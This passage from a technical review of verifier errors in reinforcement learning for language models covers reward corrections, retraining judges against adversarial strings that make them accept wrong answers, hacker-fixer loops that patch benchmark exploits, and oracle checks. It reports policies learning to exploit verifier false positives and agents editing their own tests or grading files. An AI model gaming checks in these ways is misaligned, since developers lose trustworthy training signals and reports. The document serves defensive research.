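Some of these gains may also be chance. The paper proves that correcting the reward without the new standard deviation should change nothing in ordinary GRPO. In its experiments, this correction lowered accuracy by 3.7 points with one reward model and raised it by 0.8 with the other, so differences of two or three points between single runs are weak evidence.

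The number of labels needed grows quickly as J falls. To estimate J within a relative error $\delta$, with a probability of at least $1-\eta$, El Mansouri and colleagues show that it is enough to label

$$m \ge \frac{2}{\delta^2 J^2}\,\ln\frac{4}{\eta}$$

correct responses and as many wrong ones. For 10% precision at 95% confidence, that is about 1,300 of each when J is 0.83 and 22,000 when J is 0.2. The bound is cautious and smaller samples will often do, but the dependence on J is real.

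### Why both corrections fail when errors depend on the question

Half of the reference answers in a dataset might be wrong, and the wrong ones might be mistakes that the policy tends to make. On problems with correct references, J is 1. On the others, the verifier rejects every correct response and accepts, say, 40% of the wrong ones, so J is −0.4. The average J is 0.3.

A backward correction based on that average multiplies the effect of every reward by about 3.3. This strengthens the training signal towards right answers on problems with good references and towards wrong answers on problems with bad ones. The forward correction also applies a single false-negative rate to problems where the true rate is 0% and problems where it is 100%. Neither correction can reverse the signal on the bad problems unless the developer knows which ones they are, and a developer who knew that could fix the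 references instead.

Zhu and Kang tested the forward correction on such data, with half of the labels wrong, and gave it the true noise rates. It did not consistently improve on ordinary GRPO. On BIRD's real annotation errors, models trained with the forward correction were 5.1% to 16.3% less accurate than models trained on data with the errors fixed, and one did worse than it did with ordinary GRPO.

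Using separate error rates for each type of problem, which El Mansouri and colleagues leave for future work, would help if J is positive for every type and the errors within each type are close to random. It wouldn't help with errors that depend on the response. For example, a judge that accepts any response containing a certain word would reward the same responses after the correction as before.

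### Retraining judges and hardening graders

Fixing such errors requires changing the verifier itself. Retraining the judge on the responses that fooled it works well against those responses. Gupta and Joshi report results from *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025), in which Li, Wu and Liu searched for short strings that made judges accept wrong answers and then fine-tuned the judges to reject them. Over ten runs of GRPO, the average number of false positives fell from 655 to 42, and the retrained judges prevented all eight collapses that had occurred on two datasets. But a new search found strings that the retrained judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time, so developers have to repeat the search after each round of retraining.

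For agent tasks, *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) automates the search for exploits and the repair of the verifier. One language model, the hacker, looks for a way to pass without doing the task. A second, the fixer, edits the verifier to block it. A third, the solver, then attempts the task as intended. If the new verifier rejects the solver's work, the loop undoes the edit and gives the fixer the record of the failure. The loop ends when the hacker can't find another exploit.

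The method includes a solver because a fixer can block every exploit by making the verifier too strict. Testing each edit on the reference solution alone takes less compute but is less safe. In one experiment that did this, the fixer also blocked a legitimate PyTorch function for compiling custom code, and nobody noticed because the reference solution didn't use it. The method also leaves out tasks that the solver can't complete in four attempts, which may include the hard tasks that are most useful for training.

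### Deciding what an oracle should check

An oracle can correct rewards as well as measure a verifier's errors. But the arithmetic experiments used the oracle in 10% to 50% of training steps, which is far too often when an expert needs several minutes to check each response.

If the oracle checked only accepted responses, it would read 103 of the 400 in the sample and could remove all 15 false positives, but none of the 12 false negatives. It would have to read more as the policy improves and the verifier accepts more responses.

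Moya and colleagues use a partial version of this. An oracle checks some of the accepted responses, and a correction to the update pushes the policy away from the kinds of mistake the oracle finds while protecting correct responses. They prove that this makes rewarded mistakes less likely and correct responses more likely if the correction outweighs the verifier's push towards mistakes. In their language-model experiment, accuracy had been falling as the reward rose, and the correction reversed this. The guarantee covers only the current policy, so the checks have to continue as the policy changes.

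The choice of problems sent to the oracle also matters. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Gupta and Joshi report that obtaining true labels for 20% of the problems prevented majority-vote training from collapsing when they chose the problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random.

### Which remedy fits which error

It is usually best to repair an error where it arises.

| Source of error | Remedy to try first | Main limit |
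|---|---|---|
| Wrong or incomplete reference answers | Re-verify the labels, then correct or drop them | Finds only the errors someone checks for |
| Correct answers in an unexpected form | Fix the rules, or have a small model such as TinyV review rejections | The model's own false positives |
| Tests that miss bugs | Audit the suites and repair the worst first | New tests may reject correct programs |
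| Judge that accepts empty or misleading replies | Reject replies with no answer by rule, then retrain the judge | New triggers |
| Check or rubric that omits part of the task | Change what it checks | Each task needs its own solution |
| Tests or grading files that an agent can edit | Isolate them from the agent | Work for every environment |
| Errors that are close to random | Train longer, or correct the gradient | J must be above zero |

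The wrong remedy can do harm, because a better answer checker will enforce a wrong reference more consistently. The remedy should therefore be chosen only after examining the breakdown by problem type and reading the disagreements.

Some errors enter before reinforcement learning starts. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments in which six models first learned to imitate another model's solutions, 1.2% of which exploited the verifier. Two of the six began to exploit it within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Filtering the solutions by true correctness instead of the verifier's reward removed the problem.

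Developers have little evidence of how well these remedies work outside the conditions researchers have tested. Gupta and Joshi found that nearly all studies of remedies covered only one kind of error. Researchers have tested gradient corrections on random and format-dependent errors and on real reward models, but not on false positives that a policy can learn to exploit. They have tested second-stage models mostly on the natural false negatives of rule-based checkers, and they have not tested any way of combining several judges during training.

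Only seven of the 58 studies tested a defense against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models. None showed that a single remedy could handle random, systematic and exploitable errors together. A developer who combines remedies therefore has to measure the result after each repair, using a new sample of rollouts and new probes.
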